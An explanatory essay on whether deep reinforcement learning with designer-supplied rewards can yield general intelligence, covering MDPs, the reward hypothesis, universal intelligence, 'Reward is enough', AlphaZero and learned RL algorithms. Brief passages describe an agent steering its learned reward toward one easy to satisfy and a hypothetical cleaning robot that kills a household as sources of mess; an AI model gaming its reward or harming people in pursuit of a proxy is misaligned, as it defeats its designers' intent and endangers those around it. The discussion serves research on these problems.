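# Can deep reinforcement learning reach general intelligence when its designer supplies the reward?

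## How a reward trains an agent, and what general intelligence would require

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical scores, called rewards. The agent receives rewards for its actions and, over many attempts, shifts towards whatever behaviour earns the largest total. In most systems, a human designer decides beforehand how to compute the reward. For example, a chess program might receive one point for winning a game, and a walking robot might receive a small amount for each bit of ground it covers. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), the agent learns using neural networks. Engineers have applied deep RL to board games, robots and language models.

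Critics of deep reinforcement learning argue that an agent masters only the task its reward describes and fails outside it, so a designer's reward cannot lead to general intelligence. Defenders reply that maximizing even a simple reward requires general abilities if the world is rich enough, or that designers can remove this limit by shaping, learning or adapting rewards. To judge between them, readers need to know how a reward affects an agent and what would count as general intelligence.

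### Reward, return and value

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), divides the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. Even a robot's motors usually count as part of the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new state. The rule that assigns the rewards is the reward function, and the numbers it produces are the reward signal.

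This loop is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. The state therefore has to include everything about the past that matters for the future. A single photograph of a ball in flight isn't enough, because it shows the ball's position but not its speed. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) treats the MDP as a simplification of the general case, where the agent observes only part of the state and has to keep a running internal summary of its observations.

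The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Formally, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training consists of changing those probabilities. The quantity to maximise is the expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, Rₜ₊₁ is the next reward, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it also determines how far ahead the agent has reason to plan.

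A value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a particular policy from there on. Values satisfy a recursion called the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An agent with accurate values for the best policy can therefore choose well by looking one step ahead, because the next state's value already includes the long-run consequences. Values depend heavily on the policy. Sutton and Barto describe a five-by-five grid in which one special cell gives a reward of 10 and then moves the agent to the far edge, where bumping into the wall gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.9, that cell is worth 8.8 to an agent that moves at random and 24.4 to an agent with the best policy, which walks straight back to collect the 10 again.

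### A corridor with two exits

The Czech Technical University's *discount factor example*, a set of lecture slides, uses a gridworld of four cells in a row, A, B, C and D. The agent can step left or right from B or C, and each step gives a reward of −1. A and D are exits, with rewards of 10 and 6. Without discounting, an agent in C collects −1 − 1 + 10 = 8 by going left and −1 + 6 = 5 by going right. Going left has an even larger advantage from B, so the best policy is to go left from both cells.

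The agent starts out knowing none of this. The slides give four episodes (complete runs that end at an exit), and one way to learn from them is to average the returns that followed each action. Stepping right from B led to returns of 4 and 7, an average of 5.5, while stepping left led to 9 both times. From C, stepping right returned 5 both times, and stepping left returned 6 and 8. A policy that picks the action with the higher average already goes left everywhere. The agent was given only scores for the actions it tried, not instructions on which way to go.

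If the designer alters the numbers and leaves the corridor as it is, the best policy changes:

| Reward per step | Exit A | Exit D | Best move from B | Best move from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 6 | left (9 against 4) | left (8 against 5) |
| −1 | 10 | 12 | right (10 against 9) | right (11 against 8) |
| −5 | 10 | 6 | left (5 against −4) | right (1 against 0) |
| +1 | 10 | 6 | never exit | never exit |

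If each step gives a reward of −5, a longer walk loses so much that the agent should take the nearest exit. If each step gives +1, the agent should move back and forth between B and C forever, because every lap adds to the total. The University of Waterloo's *Lecture 18 on Markov Decision Process 1* covers this sort of case under the heading "When life is good". The best choice also depends on the discount rate, γ. Under the original rewards, going left from C is better only while γ is above 0.7. Below that, the 10 is discounted so heavily for its distance that the nearby 6 is worth more.

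In the corridor the reward defines the task. Rewards can also help the agent learn a task efficiently. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) call rewards used this way "bread crumbs", a phrase they credit to Sorg. In chess, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss define the task completely, but the score arrives only at the end of the game and gives little hint of which moves earned it. Sutton and Barto warn against adding a bonus for each captured piece, because the agent might learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. They would instead put prior knowledge, such as the usefulness of capturing pieces, into the agent's initial policy or value estimates, and use the reward only to specify what the designer wants done.

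Even a reward meant only to define the task can omit part of what the designer wants. In one of their exercises, a robot gets +1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. It never gets better at escaping, because every successful run scores 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. A reward of −1 per step would have made faster escapes score higher.

### What neural networks add

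The corridor needs a table of only four entries, one for each of the two actions in each of the two cells. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that the fastest computers of their day would need thousands of years to solve its Bellman equation exactly. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, a function with far fewer adjustable numbers (weights) than the game has states. The network can represent the policy, the value estimates or a model of how the environment responds, and Murphy groups the main families of methods by the same three categories. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's estimates fit the observed returns more closely, or so that actions with high returns become more likely.

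All states share those weights, so experience in one position changes the agent's behaviour in positions it has never met, which gives it any ability it has to generalise. The agent may still be incompetent in many situations, because training improves the network mainly where the agent spends its time. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, played with exceptional skill, yet Sutton and Barto think it possible that it chose badly in a large fraction of all positions, the ones that never arise in games against experts. They count this as a strength, because the agent concentrates its learning on situations that affect its return. It is less encouraging for general intelligence, because the reward and the environment together determine which situations the agent learns to handle, and incompetence in the others does not reduce its return.

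### Goals as rewards

Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this for a designer and a learning agent as the claim that, for any goal the designer might conceive, some reward signal would express it. The hypothesis holds only under certain conditions. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be captured by any reward function that depends only on the agent's latest experience.

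The reward hypothesis often appears alongside a bolder one, the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which David Silver and colleagues proposed in 2021. According to the bolder hypothesis, intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. The reward hypothesis is about which goals a designer can write down as rewards, so it could be true even if every agent ever trained turned out to be a narrow specialist. For example, a point for each win expresses the aim of chess very well, but an agent can collect those points while knowing nothing except chess.

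According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), if all goals can be expressed as rewards and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. This follows only if "solving reinforcement learning" means being able to maximise any reward in any environment, since an agent that maximises one reward in one environment has solved only one problem.

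### Two definitions of general intelligence

That argument takes its definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007). The word "computational" excludes strength and wealth, which also help people get what they want. McCarthy expected intelligence to come in varying kinds and degrees, and saw no sense in asking whether a machine is intelligent, yes or no. His example of uneven ability was chess programs, which reached grandmaster level with few of the intellectual mechanisms a human player uses and made up the difference with enormous amounts of computation. The definition has no scale for comparing a superb chess program with a mediocre all-rounder.

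Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from a survey of psychologists' definitions and distil them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn the phrase into a formula for the universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

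- π is the agent: any rule that turns the history of observations, rewards and actions so far into probabilities for the next action.
- μ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the same history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The cap of 1 makes a discount rate unnecessary.
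- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

Some such weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and a sum with equal weights would not converge. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess. It scores very high in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight because chess takes many bits to describe. Deep Blue earns next to nothing in every other environment. They rank it below a crude learner that tabulates which action has been best rewarded after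 each observation and tries a random action one time in ten, because the crude learner picks up at least some regularity in almost any environment.

The measure has weaknesses. No program can compute K exactly, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, so Υ can only be approximated. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights are also a problem, because if chess barely counts because it is complicated, then medicine and law must barely count either, and those are the abilities most people have in mind when they speak of general intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six families of definition, including reward optimisation, and finds that none is widely accepted. Chen prefers a definition based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions.

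The exact weights matter little to the dispute about rewards, though, because any measure that spreads its weight over many different environments will put a one-game specialist near the bottom. It is enough here to define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals in a wide variety of settings, including unforeseen ones, which is what McCarthy's definition and Legg and Hutter's have in common.

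Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent, but that would limit each agent to one goal. They also considered explaining the goal in language, but that would demand too much of a dog or a simple machine. They chose a reward signal and made it part of the environment, so each μ in the sum comes with its own reward. The four rows of the corridor table have the same cells and moves, but they would count as four different environments once their rewards are scaled to fit under the cap. The agent always seeks reward, so in a narrow sense its goal never changes, but in a broader sense the goal is different in each environment and the agent has to discover it from the signal.

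By this definition, an agent can be generally intelligent when its reward comes from outside, since even the highest-scoring agent would get all its rewards from its environments. But the formula measures finished agents and doesn't specify how to build one. A designer who trains a deep RL agent on one reward in one environment is working on a single term of an infinite sum, and critics argue that progress on that term does little to improve the others.

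## The argument against externally supplied rewards, and what "external" means

The critics' case against training a general agent on a designer's reward can be set out in steps:

1. A designer fixes the reward function before the agent starts to learn.
2. The agent learns only what raises its return under that function.
3. General intelligence requires competence in situations that the designer did not foresee.
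4. No designer can write a reward that covers all of those situations.
5. Therefore the agent stays narrow, and it breaks down outside the task it trained on.

The claim that an agent learns only what raises its return is about training, and it can be true even if the agent doesn't want reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without eating a pizza to eating the pizza without reward. An agent that always chose the pizza would not be a reward optimizer in this sense, but it could still have learned nothing except how to get pizza.

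The argument depends mostly on the claim that no reward can cover what the designer did not foresee. If "cover" means listing every situation, the claim is plainly true, but a reward doesn't need such a list. A reward for winning at chess can be defined without listing any positions, yet earning it requires a player to handle positions nobody has seen before. The argument needs the stronger claim that no reward could incentivize competence in all the situations the designer did not foresee.

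Critics often support this with evidence that designers can't state exactly what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify, so the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates them. Learning the reward from people does not remove the problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that both learned and hand-specified rewards tend to mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. But an agent that pursues a bad proxy need not be narrow. It might become extremely capable, which could be worse for the designer than incompetence.

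### Who makes the argument

Mathewson's *The Reward Problem* (2024) separates two questions that researchers often treat as one. The "RL problem" is how to maximise a given reward signal efficiently. The "reward problem" is where that signal comes from, and how to turn a loose idea of good behaviour into numbers. Researchers could write reward functions for games and simulations because people had programmed those environments too, but nobody programs the real world. Mathewson concludes that reinforcement learning will not work in new environments if someone has to define a reward function for each one before an agent can act.

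Even if the reward hypothesis is right and a reward function exists for every goal, that function may be too hard to find, or it may give rewards so rarely that the agent never reaches a rewarding state and has nothing to learn from. Mathewson still expects people to keep supplying rewards and asks for better ways to convert their judgements into reward signals. External rewards are also useful because they let researchers compare several agents against the same standard.

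Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, object to tying rewards to tasks. An agent that has optimised one task's reward in a well-defined environment often struggles with new tasks, and nobody can simulate every possible world for training. They call intrinsic rewards such as curiosity a "band-aid fix", because an agent that explores one environment thoroughly may overfit to it. In their example from the building game Minecraft, an agent that seeks control over its surroundings might put all its resources into a wooden fortress suited to a forest, which would be no help in a desert. They would rather the agent learned about building techniques and materials.

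In *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, Yamada (2025) objects that the agent doesn't choose its goals. An agent has weak autonomy if it chooses how to pursue goals that others set, and strong autonomy if it can also set and revise the goals. Current reinforcement learning offers only weak autonomy because designers usually define the reward in advance. Yamada still supports the reward-is-enough hypothesis. The two positions are compatible because general intelligence, as defined here, requires only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could excel at achieving any goal it is given without ever setting one itself. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists the need for internally generated goals among the most contested questions in the field.

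*Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) presents an older version of the argument. It argues that a predefined external reward fixes the value of each stimulus, so the agent learns to map stimuli directly to rewards and may become worse at building causal models. By contrast, people watching a soccer match can find an event enormously rewarding even though it has no built-in value, because they produce the reward themselves.

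### Four properties that usually come together

These critics are objecting to different things. Mathewson's target is mainly rewards that people write by hand, Zhou and colleagues' is rewards for single tasks, Yamada's is rewards from an outside source, and the 2019 paper's is rewards that never change. The argument treats these as one fault, but they are separate properties:

- **External:** someone or something other than the learning agent sets the rule.
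- **Fixed:** the rule does not change while the agent learns.
- **Hand-written:** somebody spells out the rule as code or a formula, instead of fitting it to data.
- **Task-specific:** the rule scores success at one task.

A reward can be external, fixed, written out as a formula or code, or specific to one task, and each property can occur without the other three. If a person scores whatever an agent does, in any task, by standards that drift from day to day, the reward is external but has none of the other properties. If an agent decides early on to value discovery and never reconsiders, its reward is only fixed. If an agent writes its own scoring code and rewrites it as its interests spread, its reward is only written out. (If the writer must be human, a written-out reward is always external, which is the one real dependence among the four.) If an agent takes up the violin unprompted and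 judges its playing by ear, ever more strictly, its reward is only task-specific.

Real rewards combine the properties in various ways:

| Reward | Who or what set the rule? | Fixed? | Hand-written? | Task-specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | programmers | yes | yes | yes |
| Winning at Go | the makers of the rules, and programmers | yes | yes | yes |
| A squirrel's hunger | evolution | yes, within a lifetime | no | one need, many tasks |
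| Human ratings | the raters | only if a frozen reward model replaces them | no | depends on what they rate |
| A curiosity bonus | an engineer | yes | yes | no |

In the pole-balancing environment, a standard exercise since the 1980s, an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The reward depends on how long the pole stays up, and it has all four properties. An agent trained on it learns only to balance the pole. That would still be true if one property changed at a time, so that the reward came from a model trained on people's judgements of upright poles instead of from code, or the designer kept adjusting the scores during training, or the agent had thought up pole balancing for itself. To learn more, the agent would need a reward for more than keeping the pole up, and an environment that contained more than a cart and a pole.

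Even in Go, where the game's rules determine who wins, people had to choose the reward. AlphaGo, a program that mastered Go, received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. But Mathewson points out that rule sets for Go disagree in rare edge cases, and that it isn't always clear when a position is won. AlphaGo's developers used the Tromp–Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game. Another rule set would hardly have produced a broader agent, though.

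### Inside the body, outside the agent

The squirrel in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is harder to classify. The paper describes it as acting to maximise its consumption of food and draws the reward as an acorn, which is an object in the world, but the signal that trains the squirrel arises in its brain. Under Chen's definitions, external rewards come from scientists, companies or the environment, while internal rewards, such as the release of dopamine, originate within the subject, so the squirrel's reward signal is internal.

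In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto instead draw the line at what the agent can control. Animals and robots presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, but that computation still counts as part of the environment because the agent cannot change it at will. A squirrel, for example, cannot decide what nourishes it. The reward remains external even if the agent knows exactly how it works, since an agent can understand its reward without having power over it, just as a person can understand a Rubik's cube completely and be unable to solve it.

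In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues present a diagram that splits the environment into two parts. The external environment is the world around the animal. The internal environment is everything inside the animal except the component that learns from reward, and it produces all of the reward signals, for a meal as well as for a puzzle. The distinction between inside and outside the body therefore can't separate curiosity from hunger, since both depend on the world and on the animal's state.

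"External" can thus refer to where the computation happens, to who or what set the rule, or to what the agent can alter. Human ratings are external in all three ways. A curiosity bonus usually gets the label "internal", because it depends on the agent's own predictions or memories. The lecture slides *Reward Engineering* write the combined reward as

rₜ = rₜᵉˣᵗ + β rₜⁱⁿᵗ

where rₜᵉˣᵗ comes from the environment, the agent computes rₜⁱⁿᵗ, and β sets how much the internal part counts. The slides add that the creator of the task or the agent may engineer both. An engineer who pays an agent for visiting unfamiliar places has written the formula for novelty and chosen β, so the source of the bonus is as external as the score for the pole.

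### The regress

Critics who want the reward to come from inside the agent have to explain where the internal reward rule came from. Mathewson traces this question back through evolution. Natural selection gave animals rewards that served some measure of fitness, but the same question arises about that measure, and then about whatever basic drives lie behind it. In computer models of this process, the experimenters end the regress by choosing what counts as fitness. Singh and colleagues, for example, search for the reward function that makes simulated agents fittest across many environments, and each agent learns from the reward it receives.

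The critics' own proposals face the same regress. Zhou and colleagues would reward an agent for holding knowledge that it can rework in many distinct and predictable ways, but they wrote the formula for that reward themselves. The part of their agent that carries out tasks also still maximises an extrinsic reward for each task. Yamada describes an agent that revises its own values, but it would need a standard for telling good revisions from bad ones. The agent either had that standard from the start or adopted it under an earlier standard, whose origin raises the same question.

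Every reward, including those that shape people, has an external source if traced back far enough. This is a problem for the argument, because if an external source were enough to keep a learner narrow, people would be narrow too. A critic could answer that people's goals go beyond their rewards. According to *What General Intelligence Requires*, human goals emerge from biological drives, social pressures and the elaboration of earlier goals, and external reward signals do not fully determine them. But nobody chooses their drives or the society they grow up in. Elaborating earlier goals is more plausibly the learner's own contribution, but it concerns what the learner does with its starting rewards, not where they came from.

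### Rewards that respond to the learner

The critics' best reply is to concede that someone or something chose every reward rule, and to distinguish rules that depend on the agent's own experience from those that don't. The pole-balancing reward depends only on the pole, so it applies the same standard to a novice and an expert. A curiosity bonus depends on what the agent has already learned, so a room that earns a large bonus on the first visit earns little on the tenth, which gives the agent a reason to move on.

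*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) shows how this fits the standard mathematics. The state has two components, s = (sⁱⁿᵗ, sᵉˣᵗ), where sⁱⁿᵗ describes the inside of the animal or robot and sᵉˣᵗ describes the world around it. A reward function that takes both as input can assign a drink of water a high reward when the animal is thirsty and a low reward when it has just drunk. The internal component also includes memories and beliefs, so the reward can also depend on whether something is new or surprising to the animal or robot.

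Barto describes an experiment by Mollenauer in which rats learned to run down an alley for food. Rats that trained hungry ran faster than rats that trained well fed. Another group trained hungry and then ran when they were no longer hungry. These rats slowed down immediately, before they could learn that the food had become less rewarding, so the change in their internal state had altered their behaviour directly.

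This answers part of the 2019 complaint that predefined rewards give each stimulus an unchangeable value, because the rule can stay fixed while the value of a stimulus changes with the learner.

Singh and colleagues allow a reward function to depend on the agent's entire history, which blurs the line between fixed and changing rewards. Suppose an agent switches from reward function r₁ to r₂ after certain experiences, following a set procedure. A single unchanging function that takes the whole history as input could produce exactly the same rewards, returning r₁'s values before the switch and r₂'s values afterwards. Whether a reward counts as fixed therefore depends partly on its inputs, and it is more useful to ask how far the agent's own experience can affect what it finds rewarding.

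A responsive reward does not guarantee a general agent. A curious agent with only a cart and a pole to explore would soon run out of things to learn, and Zhou and colleagues doubt that curiosity about one environment prepares an agent for another. Responsiveness can also give the agent influence over its own goals. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, examines an agent that learns its reward function while optimising for it. If its actions affect which reward function it learns, it may do best by steering towards one that is easy to satisfy. This is a practical reason to keep the reward outside the agent's control, as Sutton and Barto do.

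## Whether one simple reward can call for every ability

If the agent doesn't control its reward, somebody has to choose it, and critics expect every choice to produce a specialist. Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind argued the opposite in "Reward is enough" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They accept that an agent learns only what raises its return. But they think that in a world as complicated as the natural one, a very wide range of abilities raises the return for many different rewards, including some that look trivial.

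### One reward, many abilities

AI researchers have often given each ability its own objective. Perception became labelling objects in images, and language became separate problems such as parsing sentences and detecting sentiment. The reward-is-enough hypothesis replaces all of these with a single objective. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember the places. It also needs some social intelligence to bluff about where the nuts are, so that other animals don't steal them.

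Silver and colleagues also imagine a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, perhaps as judged by a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. To do well, the robot would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones despite glare and clutter, predict from conversation that a mess is coming, and encourage young children to make less mess.

A designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by giving a point for each grammatical sentence. The hypothesis is much stronger, because it predicts abilities that the designer doesn't reward directly. In the most extreme example, an agent gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. Maximising this reward might require the agent to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, persuade people to help, quarry rock and shape it into new pebbles, or build a corporation that collects them.

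Silver and colleagues therefore conclude that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". A squirrel that maximised its survival time or minimised its pain would need much the same perception and movement as one that minimised its hunger. Their conclusion directly contradicts the critics' claim that no reward could incentivize competence in situations the designer did not foresee. The designer of the pebble reward did not have to consider tides or company law, because they are already part of the world. An animal that eats fruit comes across new trees, injuries, droughts and invading species without anyone dividing its life into labelled tasks. On this view, an agent needs general intelligence to keep earning one reward throughout a long and varied life.

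Silver and colleagues claim this robustness only for many rewards, not all. If an agent gets a reward of +1 at every step whatever it does, it needs no abilities to earn it. The pebble collector needs a corporation only because its reward has no upper limit. If only the first ten pebbles counted, a short walk on a beach would be enough.

The discount rate, γ, matters too. Suppose collecting by hand yields r pebbles a day forever, while building a company yields none for T days and R a day after that. Building the company gives the higher return only if γᵀR is greater than r. If it takes 1,000 days to build and γ is 0.99 per day, the company has to collect about 23,000 times as many pebbles a day as the agent could by hand. If γ is 0.999, about 2.7 times as many is enough. With the lower γ, even an agent that maximises its return perfectly might keep collecting by hand.

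### AlphaZero

The main evidence in the article comes from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that was also rewarded only for the result of each game. Earlier researchers had studied Go openings, shapes, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all of them together. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when it was ahead. The same algorithm, applied to chess, learned about king safety and piece mobility.

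Nobody had programmed these ideas into AlphaZero. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), its neural network started with random weights and learned from games against itself, generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", cites AlphaZero as proof that a simple goal can lead to enormous complexity.

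AlphaZero shows that a reward for winning can produce abilities the reward doesn't specify. But these are all board-game abilities, because its environment contained nothing else. Its developers trained a separate network for each game, so the Go player could not play chess. The algorithm was therefore more general than any agent it produced. The step from Go to the natural world is an extrapolation, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than the environments that animals face.

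### Requiring an ability and finding it

The article's reasoning can be reconstructed in five steps:

1. In a rich environment, an agent needs many different abilities to get as much reward as possible.
2. Any behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore show those abilities.
3. This is true of many rewards, including simple ones.
4. An agent that keeps improving its return by trial and error will eventually acquire whatever abilities its environment repeatedly demands.
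5. Therefore a powerful reinforcement learning agent in a rich environment will become generally intelligent.

The first three steps support the hypothesis, which describes what maximal reward would require of an agent, however it came to behave that way. The fourth step is about learning, and Silver and colleagues present it as a separate conjecture. They offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience an agent needs, and they note that one can construct environments where learning fails. Sutton told AIhub that reward is enough "for the problem", but not for the solution.

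The hypothesis could therefore be true while the conjecture is false. The fourth step assumes that the agent can always find an improvement, but a pebble collector might get stuck. Learning to read or negotiate takes time away from collecting pebbles, and these skills bring in more pebbles only after the agent has mastered several of them. Trial and error favours small changes that soon increase the reward, so the agent might perfect its walk along the beach and stop there, even though it could collect far more pebbles by running a corporation.

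Even when learning succeeds, it can take an enormous amount of experience. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the number of games AlphaZero needed to reach superhuman chess at about 20 million, played in roughly four hours. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. AlphaZero could play so many because computers simulate chess quickly and losing a game does no harm. A robot learning to cook in a real kitchen could not make 20 million attempts.

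The data scientist Herbert Roitblat made the same complaint in TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021). He argued that trial and error might be enough without time constraints, but so might an infinite number of monkeys at typewriters. Silver and colleagues reply that, besides learning from its reward, an agent can predict its observations, watch other agents, and use its own value estimates as a guide long before a reward arrives. These methods make learning faster, but the article leaves it to other researchers to measure how much.

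### What the programmers had already built in

Roitblat's longer reply, *Building artificial intelligence* in TechTalks, makes two further objections. One is that the hypothesis is circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success at achieving them, then explaining intelligence by reward maximisation is like saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive" power, a joke Roitblat takes from Molière. Sutton comes close to conceding this in the AIhub interview, where he says a general ability to maximise reward counts as intelligence "almost by definition".

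The definition is circular, but the hypothesis also predicts that language, memory and social intelligence will help an agent earn rewards that have nothing to do with them. If agents in rich environments could earn as much reward without these abilities, the hypothesis would be false under any definition of intelligence.

The other objection is that the way programmers represent a problem contains hidden assumptions. Roitblat compares AlphaZero with a neural network from the 1980s that learned the past tenses of English verbs. Critics later showed that the designers' encoding of the words' sounds already contained the information the network needed. Similarly, AlphaZero did not have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that stones may not be piled up. Its programmers gave it the rules, a method for searching possible moves, and a network that takes a board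 position and returns a probability for each move. Roitblat sees no evidence that it could learn even Monopoly. A general intelligence would have to formulate problems for itself, whereas reward can only select among the options somebody has provided.

This weakens AlphaZero as evidence for the conjecture, but it doesn't show that the reward is the problem. AlphaZero can't play Monopoly because of its inputs, outputs and search method, and it still couldn't if it had invented its own reward. Yamada, who supports the hypothesis, grants that a human-like agent needs some minimal set of components, which designers might build in or the agent might learn.

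Roitblat is also only partly right that reward can't create options. The elementary actions have to exist beforehand, but an agent can combine them in ways nobody has tried. A keyboard's hundred or so keys are enough to write any book. AlphaZero played only legal moves that people already knew, yet some of the ways it combined them surprised experts.

### The kitchen robot's missing knowledge

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022), a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, argues that a robot maximising cleanliness need not develop the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list. It could destroy every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, a person has to impose constraints and check them again whenever the household gains a pet or a child. Glukhov thinks it absurd to expect a robot to learn by trial and error that it must not kill, and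 argues that it must get this knowledge from outside beforehand.

This objection is mostly about whether the robot does what its owners want, and an agent that pursues a bad proxy can still have broad abilities. To overpower a whole family and then keep the house spotless, the robot would need perception, planning and probably some social intelligence. Designers could add the constraints to the reward, as Glukhov anticipates, but someone would have to work out what those constraints are.

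Glukhov's point about prior knowledge is harder to dismiss, but Silver and colleagues already accept a version of it. A newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it can learn about lions. They conclude that an environment can require innate knowledge, which evolution supplies in animals and designers supply in machines. The robot's knowledge that it must not harm anyone could be innate in the same way. So reward is not quite enough for a learner that starts with no knowledge, at least where the first mistake is fatal.

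Glukhov also argues that a kitchen robot has to trade off conflicting aims, and that no single reward can settle those trade-offs. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) also dispute that one number is enough.

Another argument rests on a distinction between optimisation and invention. The simplest way to protect a message from errors is to send it several times, and Glukhov allows that an optimiser might find the best number of repetitions. A block code is far more efficient, because it adds a short summary to each block of data that the receiver can use to detect and repair damage. Glukhov asserts that no agent trained on a single reward could invent a block code, however complex the agent. But the paper gives no proof, and the line between optimisation and invention is less clear than Glukhov suggests. AlphaZero found new openings by optimising a score,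 and Go players considered them inventions.

### Can a reward call for the design of agents?

In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander considers an ability that Silver and colleagues did not discuss, designing reinforcement learning agents. People have this ability, at least to some degree, so a general intelligence should have it too. If no reward could teach an agent this ability, reward would not be enough for every human ability.

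Alexander objects to arguing for the hypothesis one ability at a time. Once someone shows that an agent can learn chess, the next question is whether an agent can learn to design agents that learn chess, and then whether one can learn to design the designers. The series never ends, so a defender needs an environment that rewards agent design in general. Alexander describes one:

1. The environment picks a random number k and shows it to the agent.
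2. The agent has exactly k keystrokes in which to write the code of a new agent, the "child", along with a proof that the code really does define an agent.
3. The environment measures how good the child is and gives the result to the parent as its reward, or −1 if the submission is invalid.
4. The environment picks a new k and the process repeats.

The parent has a fixed number of keystrokes, k, to write each child, so it gains no advantage by finishing early. Suppose it can write a child worth 1 in ten keystrokes, while anything better takes at least a hundred and is worth at most 2. If the parent could submit whenever it liked, it would earn more by writing the simple child over and over.

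The difficulty is in step 3. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is an obvious candidate for the measure, but the environment could only approximate it. Alexander doubted that existing agents would produce good children in such an environment.

Researchers have since built systems that resemble parts of it. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a learning rule that a machine discovered. Silver and Singh, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", were on the team. An ordinary learning rule is an equation that specifies how an agent changes its policy after each experience. Oh and colleagues replaced the equation with a neural network that started out random. Many agents learned with this network in different environments, and the system repeatedly adjusted the network to improve their performance. The rule it discovered on 57 Atari games also worked in environments it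 had never encountered, and it matched or beat the best human-designed rules on several benchmarks. Performance improved further when the training environments were more numerous and varied. *GREMLIN* (2026), which adapts the method to a much smaller budget, estimates that the discovery took about 34 billion steps of play.

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Alexander's proposal than DiscoRL, in which no agent writes code. A language model rewrites parts of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the system trains an agent with each new version and uses the agent's return to choose which versions to keep. The search improved on its starting point in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 40%, 84% and 32% for the three algorithms tested. When the search started from stronger, publicly available programs on nine of the tasks, it still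 improved on all nine, but the median gain was only 2.6%. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates families of algorithm-design tasks. One task is to develop an algorithm that performs well on two Atari games and on further tasks that stay hidden.

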